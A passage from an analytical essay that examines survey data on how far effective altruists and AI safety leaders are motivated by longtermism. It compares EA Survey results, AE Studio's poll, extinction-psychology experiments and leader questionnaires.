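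AE Studio also asked how promising each cause was. Respondents rated global health, animal welfare and research into priorities above AI risk and existential risk, although they had expected those two to be rated highest. Most called AI risk "somewhat promising" and thought others would call it "very promising".

AE Studio suggested that respondents had mistaken the priorities of major funders such as Open Philanthropy for those of the community, which would mean that effective altruists overestimate how longtermist their movement is. A simpler possibility is that the respondents judged the community fairly accurately. They were predicting the views of the whole community, but AE Studio compared their predictions with answers from a group that mostly excluded technical alignment researchers. Their prediction that over 40% would favour longtermism is not far from the 46% who accepted the EA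 Survey's statement, although the wording differs.

One commenter asked whether respondents saw AI safety only as a longtermist cause or also expected a catastrophe in the near term. AE Studio answered that its questions did not distinguish between these views. The ratings for AI risk and for existential risk in general had similar distributions, but respondents could have had either time frame in mind for both.

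### The dispute over "lukewarm"

AE Studio originally reported that effective altruists had "lukewarm views about longtermism". Moss objected, citing the EA Survey's larger and broader samples. In his data, global poverty was only slightly ahead of AI risk across the whole sample, and animal welfare was well behind both. More engaged respondents favoured longtermist causes and less engaged respondents favoured near-termist ones, so he thought "divided" described the community better than "lukewarm".

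AE Studio replied that its sample was almost entirely highly engaged people, whereas the EA Survey included many with looser ties. This doesn't explain the difference, because greater engagement should have raised support for AI as a cause. Moss looked separately at more than 500 respondents who worked for effective altruist organisations and at 800 doing direct work on a cause. Both groups rated AI risk and biosecurity highest. AE Studio found no significant difference in views of AI between newer and longer-standing members of its own sample, though it conceded that years in the movement were an imperfect measure of involvement.

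Another possible explanation is that AE Studio, besides leaving out people whose jobs were in technical AI safety, seems to have reached an unusually large number of animal advocates. Its list of donations records 164 choices of charity by effective altruists, so around a third of the sample either did not qualify or did not choose. Of the 164, 81 chose an animal charity, 56 chose one working on global health or poverty, and only 22 chose the Long-Term Future Fund or a biosecurity organisation. Animal charities received half the donations, while EA Survey respondents in 2024 wanted to give animals about a quarter of the movement's resources. However, a donation of $40 is an imperfect guide to someone's priorities, and none of the chosen recipients works only on AI safety.

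The surveys also differed in wording. AE Studio asked whether a cause was "promising", while Rethink Priorities' EA Survey asked how much priority it should have. Respondents could call every cause very promising in the first survey and make every cause a top priority in the second. AE Studio presumed the EA Survey did not allow this, so the contrast is smaller than it supposed. Moss thought "promising" might suggest something new or undeveloped. He could imagine people calling animal welfare promising for that reason, but hardly global health, one of the movement's oldest and largest causes.

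He also separated three things that AE Studio had treated as one: belief in longtermism, support for longtermist causes, and approval of the movement's shift towards them. A longtermist might not want the movement to have a primary focus, or might think its leaders had handled the shift badly. Someone who personally puts AI first might have no opinion on what others should do.

This distinction helps to explain why answers to the two surveys were distributed differently. Answers to the EA Survey's statement had two peaks, while AE Studio's results were spread around the middle with a slight lean towards disagreement. Both results can be right, because people can feel strongly about a philosophical claim and have milder opinions about the direction of a movement. An average may not show this difference, since answers on a five-point scale average 3 both when 100 lukewarm people all choose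 the middle and when 50 people strongly agree and 50 strongly disagree. AE Studio later changed its heading to say that effective altruists were "not collectively aligned" about longtermism, which fits both sets of results better.

In its defence, AE Studio cited research by Rethink Priorities on why people were dissatisfied with the movement, in which 22% of respondents mentioned its choice of causes and 16% mentioned too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. Moss replied that these complaints came from dissatisfied people, and that very few had named a cause they wanted the movement to favour instead. Both sides accepted that a significant minority thought the movement had gone too far towards AI and longtermism.

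Much larger samples contradict AE Studio's ranking of causes, so it can't be taken to describe active effective altruists in general. Its result on the movement's primary focus is more reliable. In a random sample of 250, a figure of 25% would have a margin of error of about five points, so chance alone would not produce a gap between 25% and 45%. At least among the people AE Studio reached, more opposed making longtermist causes the main focus than supported it. An organisation that wanted those people to support its AI work would have had good reason to avoid presenting that work as longtermist, whatever its own staff believed.

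### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

Psychologists have tested concern for the future without using the word "longtermism" at all. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst:

- no catastrophe;
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population;
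- a catastrophe that immediately kills everyone.

Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, 80% of people dying as worse, and everyone dying as the worst. The researchers then asked these participants which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or the one between 80% dead and everyone dead. Parfit's version used a nuclear war that killed 99%. Schubert and colleagues lowered the figure to make it more believable that humanity could recover.

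The question isolates concern for the future because counting only immediate deaths leads to the opposite answer. In a world of 8 billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80% takes 6.4 billion lives, and killing everyone else takes another 1.6 billion. A person who counts only those deaths should say the first loss is four times as bad as the second. To judge the second loss worse, a person has to believe that extinction destroys something more, such as the lives of future generations or everything humanity might still achieve.

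However, the required concern for the future is modest, since it only has to outweigh the difference of 4.8 billion deaths. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, valuing each future life at about one twenty-thousandth of a present one would be enough. Judging extinction to be uniquely bad in this sense therefore requires much less concern for the future than agreeing that the far future matters most.

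Few members of the public thought extinction uniquely bad without prompting. Schubert and colleagues surveyed people in the United Kingdom and the United States, Oxford students, and people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Some participants answered altered versions of the question. The table gives the share who thought extinction uniquely bad, counting only participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

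| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | Supporters of existential risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

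The altered versions help explain the public's answers. More people focused on the loss of the species when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe caused sterility instead of immediate deaths, although the sterility result was not statistically significant in the United States. A short reminder about the long-term consequences roughly doubled the share who thought extinction uniquely bad. Many people had apparently given the standard answer without thinking about the future, rather than after considering future generations and deciding that they don't matter.

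Without a reminder, 24 of 28 supporters of existential risk reduction (86%) saw extinction as uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggested that this view may be a key motive for devoting oneself to preventing extinction. The gap between 86% and about 20% is far too large to be due to sampling error, but with so few participants, the true figure for similar supporters could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 94%.

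It is harder to tell whether these participants joined the movement because they found extinction uniquely bad or came to see it that way after joining. The researchers recruited them through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups devoted to existential risk, where people were likely to have met Parfit's argument already. Of the 196 people recruited, the researchers analysed only those who put existential risk first. Comparing them with effective altruists who preferred other causes would have shown whether the judgment was particular to people who prioritised existential risk or common throughout the movement.

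The phrase "reducing existential risk" was also likely to attract longtermists. Someone who worried about AI mainly for their children's sake might have described their cause differently. The result is good evidence that concern for humanity's future was normal among committed supporters of existential risk reduction in 2019, but it can't be extended to everyone who works on AI safety now.

The public's answers also show that people can want to prevent extinction without regarding it as uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues asked a separate American sample of 183 people how strongly they felt that human extinction needed to be prevented, and the average answer was 6.01 out of 7. Many of them presumably thought the deaths of everyone alive were enough reason to prevent it.

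More recent experiments raise doubts about how much such beliefs influence people's priorities. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 62.7% of an American sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked it against seven other goals, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

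Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve the highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it fell to 9.5% among participants who first considered a threat to a city of one million people, which made the much larger stakes of extinction more obvious. By their own standards, more of these participants should have put extinction first. Yet when asked to divide limited resources between extinction risks and other social problems, they gave extinction no more priority than the others did. Training people for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply a disaster's probability by its severity did not raise the priority they gave extinction either.

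These participants were members of the public, and effective altruists have usually spent far longer thinking about such comparisons. But EA Survey respondents also judge the longtermism statement on its own, so some of the 46% who agreed might give the far future less weight when choosing between two jobs.

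## Changed minds or changed membership

The rise of AI risk in the EA Survey's ratings could be due to individuals changing causes or to different people answering. The most direct evidence on individuals is fairly old and comes from a 2019 question asking people whether they remembered changing causes, and from a comparison of the same people's answers in 2015 and 2017.

### Remembered changes of cause

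In the 2019 EA Survey, Rethink Charity asked respondents whether they now prioritised a different cause from the one they favoured when they first got involved. Of the 1,944 people who answered, 42% said they did. They had been in the movement slightly longer than the others (3.6 years on average, compared with 3.2) and were about four years younger. Highly engaged people were more likely to have switched.

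When 784 people described the cause they had started with, 57% of the answers named global poverty and 11% climate change. The researchers did not ask what people had switched to. About 54% of switchers picked the long-term future when they had to choose one broad cause from a short list, but that may not be the cause they had switched to. Among switchers who had started with global poverty and now gave a single cause the top rating, AI risk was the most common top cause, but most were spread across many other causes.

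In 2019, people who had switched causes were much more likely to choose the long-term future than people who had not. Of the 40.8% of respondents who chose it, 55% remembered starting with a different cause, though some of them may only have moved from one existential risk to another. Switchers who chose the long-term future were therefore about 22% of the whole sample, and non-switchers who chose it about 18%. Since 42% of respondents were switchers, about 53% of switchers chose the long-term future, compared with 32% of non-switchers. Global poverty had the opposite pattern, as 84% of the people who chose it had never changed cause.

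Memory is a weak basis for these figures. A later survey of the same community shows that recollections can be wrong after only a year. At the end of 2022, soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, a group of respondents rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.4 out of 10. A year later, the same people recalled rating it 6.9. The researchers suggested that they may have been thinking of a slightly later low point. But respondents in 2019 often had to recall their views from three or more years earlier, and someone who now works on AI may easily forget how little it once interested them.

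Even if respondents remembered perfectly which causes they used to favor, their answers wouldn't show whether their ethical views had changed. The 2019 answers also come only from people who were still involved, so they exclude anyone who left because they disliked the movement's growing interest in AI.

### The same people in 2015 and 2017

Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time*, used a panel, which doesn't rely on people remembering their earlier views. They matched 184 people who had taken both the 2015 and 2017 surveys, using scrambled email addresses to keep them anonymous. For each cause, they took the number of people who had started rating it top or near-top and subtracted the number who had stopped.

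AI had the largest net gain, at 29 people, with 36 raising it to a top or near-top priority and seven lowering it from that level. The share of this group giving AI a high rating therefore rose by 16 percentage points in two years without anyone joining or leaving. If people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split as uneven as 36 to 7 would occur about once in 100,000 tries. These shifts are the clearest evidence that changes of mind contributed to AI's rise.

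Far-future causes other than AI gained 14 people, so some of the panel may have become more longtermist in general, rather than just more worried about AI. Politics lost 13 people.

Seventeen people lowered their rating of global poverty and nine raised it, a net loss of eight that could easily be chance. A larger shift occurred in who called it the single top priority, with 35 people ceasing to do so and only 11 starting. At least 18 of the 35 still rated it near the top, so most of the movement away from poverty came from people placing other causes alongside it at the top.

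Newcomers may have pulled the averages towards poverty and away from AI. In 2017, people who had joined in 2014 or later were more favourable to poverty and less favourable to AI than people who had joined earlier. Members could be starting with poverty and moving towards AI as they learn more. But Hurford and Barnett could not rule out that the 2017 newcomers had different views from the start, because newcomers in the 2015 survey had been less favourable to poverty than veterans were. If the 2017 newcomers did start with different views, the panel moved towards AI despite new members' influence on the average.

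These 184 people were fewer than one in ten of the 2015 respondents, and all of them were interested enough to take a second survey. The panel records people moving towards AI and the far future, but it ended years before many organisations dropped the word "longtermism", so it can't show whether any of these people later abandoned the longtermist case.

### The effect of a more engaged sample

Highly engaged people made up 44% of respondents in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. Because they favour longtermist causes more than other respondents do, their growing share could have raised support for those causes even if nobody changed their mind.

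The 2022 rates in *EA Survey* are enough to estimate the effect. Weighting the 47% of highly engaged respondents and 26% of the others who favoured only longtermist causes by the size of each group reproduces the overall figure:

0.55 × 47% + 0.45 × 26% = 37.6%

Replacing the 2022 proportions with those from 2019 gives:

0.44 × 47% + 0.56 × 26% = 35.2%

The same calculation works for people who favoured only near-termist causes, who were 13% of the highly engaged and 31% of the rest.

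| Highest rating given only to | With the 2022 mix | With the 2019 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes | 37.6% | 35.2% |
| Near-termist causes | 21% | 23% |
| Longtermist lead | About 16 points | About 12 points |

The rise in engagement therefore added a little over two percentage points to the longtermist share. The two groups differ by 21 points, so changing the total by ten points would require almost half the sample to move from one group to the other.

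This calculation assumes that each group would have answered in 2019 as it did in 2022, but ratings of AI, biosecurity and nuclear security rose within both groups. The 35.2% is therefore hypothetical, not the actual level of support in 2019. Using only two levels of engagement could also hide changes in who makes up each level.

A less obvious assumption is that each person's engagement is fixed. If someone was mildly involved in 2019 but had become highly involved and come to favour AI by 2022, their change of opinion would count here as a change in the mix. The two points may therefore include some changes of mind. They also leave out any effect of changes in age, nationality or occupation.

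The proportion of highly engaged respondents hardly changed between 2022 and 2024. The 2024 budget shares for longtermist causes (38.9% among the highly engaged, 29.7% among the others and 35.0% overall) imply that about 58% of the people who answered were highly engaged, and similar calculations for other questions in the survey give about 55%. A change in this proportion therefore can't explain AI's further rise after 2022 or the slight fall in agreement with longtermism.

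Age is a more plausible explanation for that fall, because older respondents are less likely to accept longtermism. The average age of respondents rose from 30.6 in 2022 to 32.4 in 2024, close to the two-year increase expected if nobody had joined or left. New people did join, but they did little to lower the average age. Undergraduates fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024.

A much larger fall may have happened earlier. Moss reported that 68.5% of respondents agreed with an explicit statement of longtermism in 2020 and 17.7% disagreed. In 2022, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed. More engaged respondents tend to be more longtermist, so the rise in engagement should have increased agreement. But the 2022 question was introduced as new, so the wording had probably changed. Stricter wording could account for much or perhaps all of the drop, so the two surveys don't establish a trend.

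### Who left after FTX

In December 2022, the month after FTX collapsed, Rethink Priorities collected 1,312 responses to questions about the crisis. Of the respondents, 38% said they were less likely to publicly associate with effective altruism. Supporters of near-termist causes were more likely than others to say this, and supporters of longtermist causes were less likely. 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's principles or philosophy, while 66% disagreed. Respondents were much more worried about the movement's organisations and their leaders, so the scandal seems unlikely to explain any widespread loss of belief in longtermism.

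The same researchers ran a follow-up survey between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, with 398 respondents. Average satisfaction was 6.77 out of 10, down from 6.99 just after the collapse. While 39% said they had become less engaged over the previous year, 29% said they had become more engaged. In addition, 31% said they had stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas.

The figures AE Studio cited come from the 304 respondents who chose to explain their dissatisfaction. Of these, 22% named the choice of causes as a very important reason, and 16% named the focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. About two-thirds of the people who complained about causes objected to the focus on AI and related ideas, and many of the others wanted more attention for animals or global health. Leadership (20%), diversity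 and inclusion (19%) and scandals (18%) were similarly common reasons. In 2019, a mismatch with the movement's priorities was already the second most common explanation from people whose interest had declined, behind being too busy.

If people left because they preferred near-termist causes, the remaining community would look more longtermist. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss found that people who preferred longtermist causes to near-termist ones were more satisfied with the community (a correlation of 0.25) and more likely to expect to be involved in three years (0.29). Both relationships remained after they controlled for engagement, age, gender and other characteristics.

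But departures could also lower average longtermism. Suppose that 46 of 100 members accept longtermism and 20 members leave. The share of longtermists rises to 50% if six of the leavers are longtermists, but falls to 42.5% if 12 are. It could fall if people who came to the movement through AI safety took jobs in the field and gradually stopped thinking of themselves as effective altruists. They would no longer answer the EA Survey, though they might be as longtermist as before.

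The 2022 correlations suggest that departures would raise the remaining members' average support for longtermism, though probably only slightly. If the fifth of respondents least likely to stay had all left, a correlation of 0.29 would imply an increase of only about 0.1 standard deviations in the average preference for longtermist causes, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. The effect on agreement with longtermism itself would probably be smaller, since agreement and cause preference are only partly related. Attrition on that scale could hide a slight decline in belief among people who stayed, but not a large one.

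By 2024, how highly people rated AI risk or global poverty had little connection with whether they expected to stay in the movement. The people most unhappy with its priorities may already have left. The comparison with 2022 isn't exact, because the 2022 correlation used the difference between two groups of causes, while the 2024 results looked at each cause separately.

The follow-up survey after FTX included a small panel on satisfaction, which shows how a change in the overall average can differ from the change among the same people over time. Satisfaction fell by 0.41 points among people whom the researchers could match to their 2022 answers, but by only 0.22 points between the two full samples. Given the uncertainty, the real difference could be zero. The matched people had also been more satisfied than average to begin with, so even a panel can miss those most likely to leave.

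No comparable panel result has appeared for belief in longtermism. Matching the responses of people who rated the EA Survey's statement on longtermism in both 2022 and 2024 would provide one.

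## Polls of movement leaders and invited AI safety experts

Leaders of effective altruist organisations have more say than ordinary members over what the movement funds and how it presents AI risk to outsiders. In 2019, 2023 and 2024, they answered questionnaires about the movement's priorities. The last two also covered whether outreach on AI safety should leave effective altruism out. None covered the leaders' own reasons for caring about AI risk.

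### Who answered

The questionnaires went to people invited to an annual meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has organised since 2016. It started as the Leaders Forum, became the Coordination Forum in 2020 and has been the Meta Coordination Forum since 2022, according to the EA Forum reference page *Meta Coordination Forum*. "Meta" refers to work on the movement itself. A few dozen people attend to compare plans, but they don't make decisions as a group.

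CEA chooses the forum's guests, and its criteria have changed. In 2019 it wanted people who shape the movement's overall direction. In *EA Leaders Forum*, Gertler (2019) reported answers from 33 of the 56 people sent that year's questionnaire. Six of the 33 worked for Open Philanthropy and four for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. None of the employers he named specialised in global poverty. A commenter complained that the list left out GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and leaned towards groups concerned with existential risk. Gertler agreed that the event "did skew longtermist" and recommended the EA Survey for a more representative picture.

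The organisers of the 2023 meeting tried to invite a group that reflected the mix of community-building work at the time. CEA's *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023) warned that the result was not a "canonical list" of leaders. One reader noticed that only one person on the public list worked primarily on animal advocacy, and several organisers of national groups saw nobody who represented them. Another reader pointed out that many people who build the AI safety field had not been invited.

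The 2024 meeting had two themes, the movement's brand and its funding. According to CEA's *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024), the organisers picked people who could help with those themes, including a few specialists who did not lead an organisation in the movement.

The averages therefore describe the people CEA invited that year, though they may still resemble the views of committed members. Todd (2020), in *New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community*, compared the 2019 leaders with respondents to that year's EA Survey and found that the leaders' priorities matched those of the most engaged half fairly well. He estimated that half to be 1,000 to 2,000 people.

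The leaders' answers are also less independent of each other than answers from strangers would be. In an anonymous supplement to the 2023 questionnaire, 23 people rated how far their organisation's priorities ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy, from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for CEA. A change in one large funder's priorities could therefore have moved the leaders' average answer even if few of them had reconsidered the question themselves.

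### Dividing the movement's resources

All three questionnaires asked roughly what percentage of resources the movement should devote to each area over the next five years. Gertler reported that leaders in 2019 gave an average of 54.3% to long-term causes, 23.5% to short-term causes and 20.3% to meta work. He grouped the areas himself after the answers came in, counting AI, biosecurity, other extinction risks and "broad longtermist work" as long-term. Almost every respondent gave something to all three groups. Gertler said he wouldn't rely much on the figures, because most people had probably answered very quickly.

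In August 2023, 41 of the 45 people who received the questionnaire replied, and 38 answered the question about resources. This time it asked what the movement's work should be "in service of".

| Purpose of the work | Average share, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Reducing existential risk from AI | 47% |
| Helping humans in the near term | 14% |
| Helping animals in the near term | 12% |
| Reducing existential risk from pandemics and biotechnology | 12% |
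| Improving the long-term future in other ways | 9% |
| Reducing other existential risks | 7% |

The three kinds of existential risk add up to about 65%. Leaders disagreed widely about AI's share, which had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. When the organisers asked what mistakes the movement might be making, three people worried that its resources were shifting too far towards AI safety, while others thought the movement had not responded enough to progress in AI.

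The 9% for other ways of improving the long-term future is the most informative figure about motive. Concern for people alive today can't justify work whose benefits arrive centuries later, so at least some leaders seem to have had longtermist reasons. Many longtermists believe that preventing extinction is the best way to help future generations, so the small share doesn't show that these reasons were weak. The category also included research into priorities, which people can support without being longtermists.

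The 65% is harder to interpret because the "near term" category for humans excluded any work aimed directly at existential risk. A leader who feared that AI would kill their own children had to put that concern under AI.

In 2024, Rethink Priorities ran the survey with CEA and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 25 attendees took part. On average, they would give 45.2% of resources to longtermist causes (including global catastrophic risks), 23.8% to near-term work for animals and 22.6% to near-term work for humans. Individual answers for the longtermist share ranged from about 25% to 80%. In a second question with a longer list of causes, AI received 26.8%, global health 15.7%, farmed animals 14.7%, community building 10.2% and biosecurity 8.2%. Highly engaged respondents to the EA Survey a few months later wanted 38.9% to go to longtermist causes, only about six points less than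 the leaders did.

### Why the 2024 shares look so much lower

Within about a year, AI's share fell from 47% to 27%, and the combined share for existential risk and the long-term future fell from 74% to 45%. These declines suggest that leaders lost confidence in AI safety.

Part of this comes from how the surveys treated meta work. In 2019 it was a separate category and received a fifth of the total. In 2023 leaders divided resources between direct and meta work in a separate question, so a programme that trains AI safety researchers could count towards AI in the main question. Leaving out meta and miscellaneous work makes the three surveys easier to compare. For 2019, this gives 54.3 ÷ (54.3 + 23.5) = 70%.

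| Survey | Long-term and existential-risk work, share of all resources | Share after leaving out meta and other work |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 54% | 70% |
| 2023 | 74% | 74% |
| 2024 | 45% | 49% |

The apparent rise between 2019 and 2023 nearly disappears, but the drop in 2024 does not.

AI's share needs a similar correction, because the detailed question in 2024 had separate entries for community building and for research into priorities, which together received about 16%. Without them, AI's share rises from 27% to about 32%, still about 15 points below the 2023 figure. But the 2024 question asked only about financial resources, while the 2023 question covered all resources, including people's careers. One leader commented in 2023 that the right split for funding should look very different from the right split for the thousand most engaged effective altruists. The longer list of options in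 2024 may also have lowered AI's share, because people tend to give a little to each option they find worthwhile, and most of the minor causes received 3% to 5%.

The guests also changed. Only 14 of the 31 people on the public list for 2024 had been on the 2023 list. If the people who answered turned over at the same rate, and those who returned still gave long-term causes an average of 74%, the newcomers would have needed to average about 29% to bring the overall figure down to 49%. That is close to the lowest answer anyone gave, so this kind of turnover probably can't explain the whole drop. It could explain more if the people who left the list were more longtermist than those who stayed. Both lists are also incomplete, because some guests preferred not to appear.

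The most likely explanation is a combination of new guests, different questions and perhaps some changes of mind. Nobody has matched individual leaders' answers across the two years, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed. Attendees in 2024 also had only 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two later said they felt rushed.

Rethink Priorities instead compared the 2024 answers with those from 2019, when the questionnaire used a similar list of causes. On this comparison, the closest available match of questions, the share leaders gave to AI work was about the same in both years. Global health rose from 10.9% to 16.2% and farmed animals from 9.5% to 15.2%, while research into priorities fell from 9.4% to 5.5%. (The 2024 figures here are slightly higher than those above, probably because Rethink Priorities rescaled them to fit the older list.) The near-term causes gained at the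 expense of other work, although here too the guests were different.

No leader survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. Several attendees published memos they had written for the 2025 meeting, so it did take place. Organisers have surveyed attendees every year but published only some of the results, so later answers may exist in private. *Community Polls for the Community* (Aldred, 2025) put some of the leaders' questions to users of the movement's discussion forum, and *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) also covers a different group, so neither can show what the movement's leaders now think.

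### Keeping effective altruism out of AI safety outreach

Leaders worried about how their ideas sounded to outsiders well before ChatGPT or the collapse of FTX. Gertler's impression was that most attendees at the 2019 meeting did not mind research on strange topics, but were concerned about publicity that would make a newcomer's first impression of the movement "a group of people doing highly speculative research" with no obvious connection to the public good.

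Some organisations were already avoiding explicit links with effective altruism. When a reader asked which groups had sent people in 2019, Gertler declined to answer because one of them had asked him not to. He explained that an organisation might avoid such a link if it worked almost entirely in circles where the movement had a mixed reputation. The reader doubted that this was the real reason, since few outsiders would see the list, but Gertler insisted that it was.

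The 2023 questionnaire asked about presentation directly. Leaders rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1, "strongly disagree", to 7, "strongly agree".

| Statement | Average, 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into effective altruism | 5.7 |
| Most EA outreach should include discussion of AI safety | 5.6 |
| Most AI safety outreach should not present EA ideas or assume EA frameworks | 5.4 |
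| Top universities should have separate student groups for EA and AI safety | 5.4 |
| EA principles should be a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 |

The second and third statements show that leaders thought people who came to hear about effective altruism should also hear about AI safety, but that people who came to hear about AI safety usually didn't need to hear about effective altruism. The leaders were divided on whether to promote AI safety more than other EA ideas.

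In their comments, leaders said that confusing effective altruism with AI safety could harm both, that effective altruists had too narrow a view of AI safety, and that nobody should have to accept the movement's assumptions to work on AI safety. Several thought that, however separate the two were, people should make clear which one they were promoting. One leader warned against rebranding to escape the movement's history, including the FTX scandal, and did not want people to turn to AI safety for bad reasons.

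In 2024, respondents again agreed strongly about outreach and about the field's need for people from outside the movement. Their answers differed significantly from the previous year's on only one statement, that AI safety should be promoted more than other EA ideas. Leaders now leaned slightly against it, and the average had fallen by more than one point on the seven-point scale. Rethink Priorities reports a p-value of 0.002, which means that if the two groups held the same view on average, chance would produce a gap at least this large about twice in a thousand comparisons.

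The low p-value suggests the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but Rethink Priorities warned that it might come from a change in who attended. A meeting about the movement's brand could easily attract people who want it to represent more than AI. With so few respondents, only large differences could reach statistical significance, so the lack of significant change on the other statements does not prove that opinion stayed the same.

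The fall also concerns how much the movement should emphasize AI safety when promoting its ideas, not which reasons people should give for it. A leader could want less emphasis on AI safety and still give longtermist reasons for it.

### The invited AI safety experts

The organisers of the 2023 meeting also wanted to know what people in AI safety thought of the connection. Justen, Base and Li, who worked for CEA, sent a questionnaire to 54 experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research, and 19 replied. Eight worked only on governance, eight only on technical problems, and three on both. All were concerned about catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

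A majority of the 19 respondents, which could be as few as ten people, agreed that most EA-branded organisations hoping to contribute to AI safety should drop the brand. Justen and colleagues cautioned that the respondents were experts whom experienced CEA staff already knew. Such people are likely to be friendlier to effective altruism than others in the field, which makes the result more notable.

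Despite this wish, most respondents thought that engaging with effective altruism generally improved people's work on AI safety, because it encouraged clear reasoning, sensible prioritisation and taking the risks seriously. The drawbacks they mentioned included associations with "cultiness" and a tendency to direct promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive problems. Respondents were evenly split on whether people outside the movement who did important AI safety work saw it favourably or unfavourably, and several gave neutral answers.

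These experts therefore tended to value what people learned from effective altruism but to want organisations to stop using its name. Governance specialists agreed much more strongly than technical researchers that the field should include many more people from outside the movement. That could be because governance work depends on persuading officials who have no loyalty to effective altruism, though comparisons between groups of eleven are very uncertain.

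The experts differed even more widely than the leaders on what share of the movement's resources should go to AI safety over the next one to two years. Those who answered directly gave figures from about 20% to about 100%. Two worried that going nearly "all in" would tie the field too closely to the movement's brand.

### Dropping EA ideas and hiding longtermism

In 2023, leaders wanted about three-quarters of resources to go to existential risk and the long-term future, but agreed that most AI safety outreach should leave EA ideas out. These answers might suggest that leaders remained longtermists in private and decided to conceal it, but they don't establish that.

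But the statement they agreed with was about "EA ideas" and "EA frameworks", which cover much more than longtermism, including comparing charities by cost-effectiveness, choosing a cause impartially and picking a career for its impact. A computer scientist can understand that an AI system might escape human control without hearing about any of these, so leaving them out may simply make a talk shorter and clearer.

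Leaders also treated the separation as normal for a maturing field. The statement that received the most agreement in 2023 compared AI safety with global health and animal welfare, where most of the workforce has never been involved with effective altruism. Leaders also leaned towards promoting effective giving independently of the movement, with an average of 4.65 out of 7. An appeal to donate to malaria prevention involves no longtermism, so at least some of the preference for separate outreach must have causes other than a wish to hide longtermism.

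In September 2023, 36 other members of the movement answered many of the same questions as the leaders in an open survey. Michel Justen, who summarised the responses with help from language models, considered them unlikely to be representative. Those who wanted to separate AI safety from effective altruism gave several reasons. Five people feared that a close association with effective altruism would make the public sceptical of AI safety and could hinder policy work. Some thought people should be able to join the AI safety field without first learning a whole ideology. Others wanted to protect effective altruism from AI safety, because they felt AI had come to dominate the movement and left less room for people working on other causes.

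Some leaders were also concerned about reputation. In 2023, two worried that poor communication was linking the movement with narrow interests or "weird ideologies". They may well have had longtermism in mind, though the published summary doesn't mention it. But three leaders proposed giving AI safety and longtermist causes a separate identity from effective altruism. That would remove the EA label from AI safety but keep its association with longtermism. Another leader listed "trying to shape policies without transparency" among the movement's possible mistakes.

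The weaker support for making EA principles a core part of the AI safety field also fits poorly with a plan to hide the philosophy. The statement's example was scope sensitivity, which means caring more about a harm the more people it affects, and the longtermist argument depends on this principle. Leaders were divided over whether to teach it to the field, but their average of 4.6 was above the midpoint, so more of them probably leaned towards spreading the idea than keeping it within the movement.

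## Surveys and interviews of people who work on AI safety

Researchers have often asked people who work on AI safety how likely they think a catastrophe is and what might prevent it, but seldom why they want to prevent it. The likelihood estimates are still relevant to motive, because someone who expects a large near-term danger has enough reason to work on it without considering later generations.

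### The 2026 summit survey

CEA runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, the organisers surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the report on the results. The organisers said they had checked all the report's claims by hand.

Respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and none was below 5%.

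Respondents also estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and 73% of respondents put that date at 2035 or earlier. Some said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had left out manual work.

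These figures describe the people CEA invited. One critic said the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, given them memos by central figures in that cluster, and then presented their poll answers as the view of leaders in AI safety. The critic guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed about the selection but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed, because attendees decided by vote which memos became prominent and many people had probably answered before reading them.

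Another commenter listed five groups with different outlooks, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers and people associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. An attendee thought two or three of the five had decent representation. A third critic observed that people who expect AGI to be far off have less reason to become AI safety leaders, so the AGI dates are probably biased early, just as the risk estimates are biased high.

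Selection bias is an even bigger problem for questions about motive. An effective altruist organisation drew up the guest list for a meeting about existential security, so longtermists were probably more common there than in AI safety as a whole.

### What a 25% risk implies about motive

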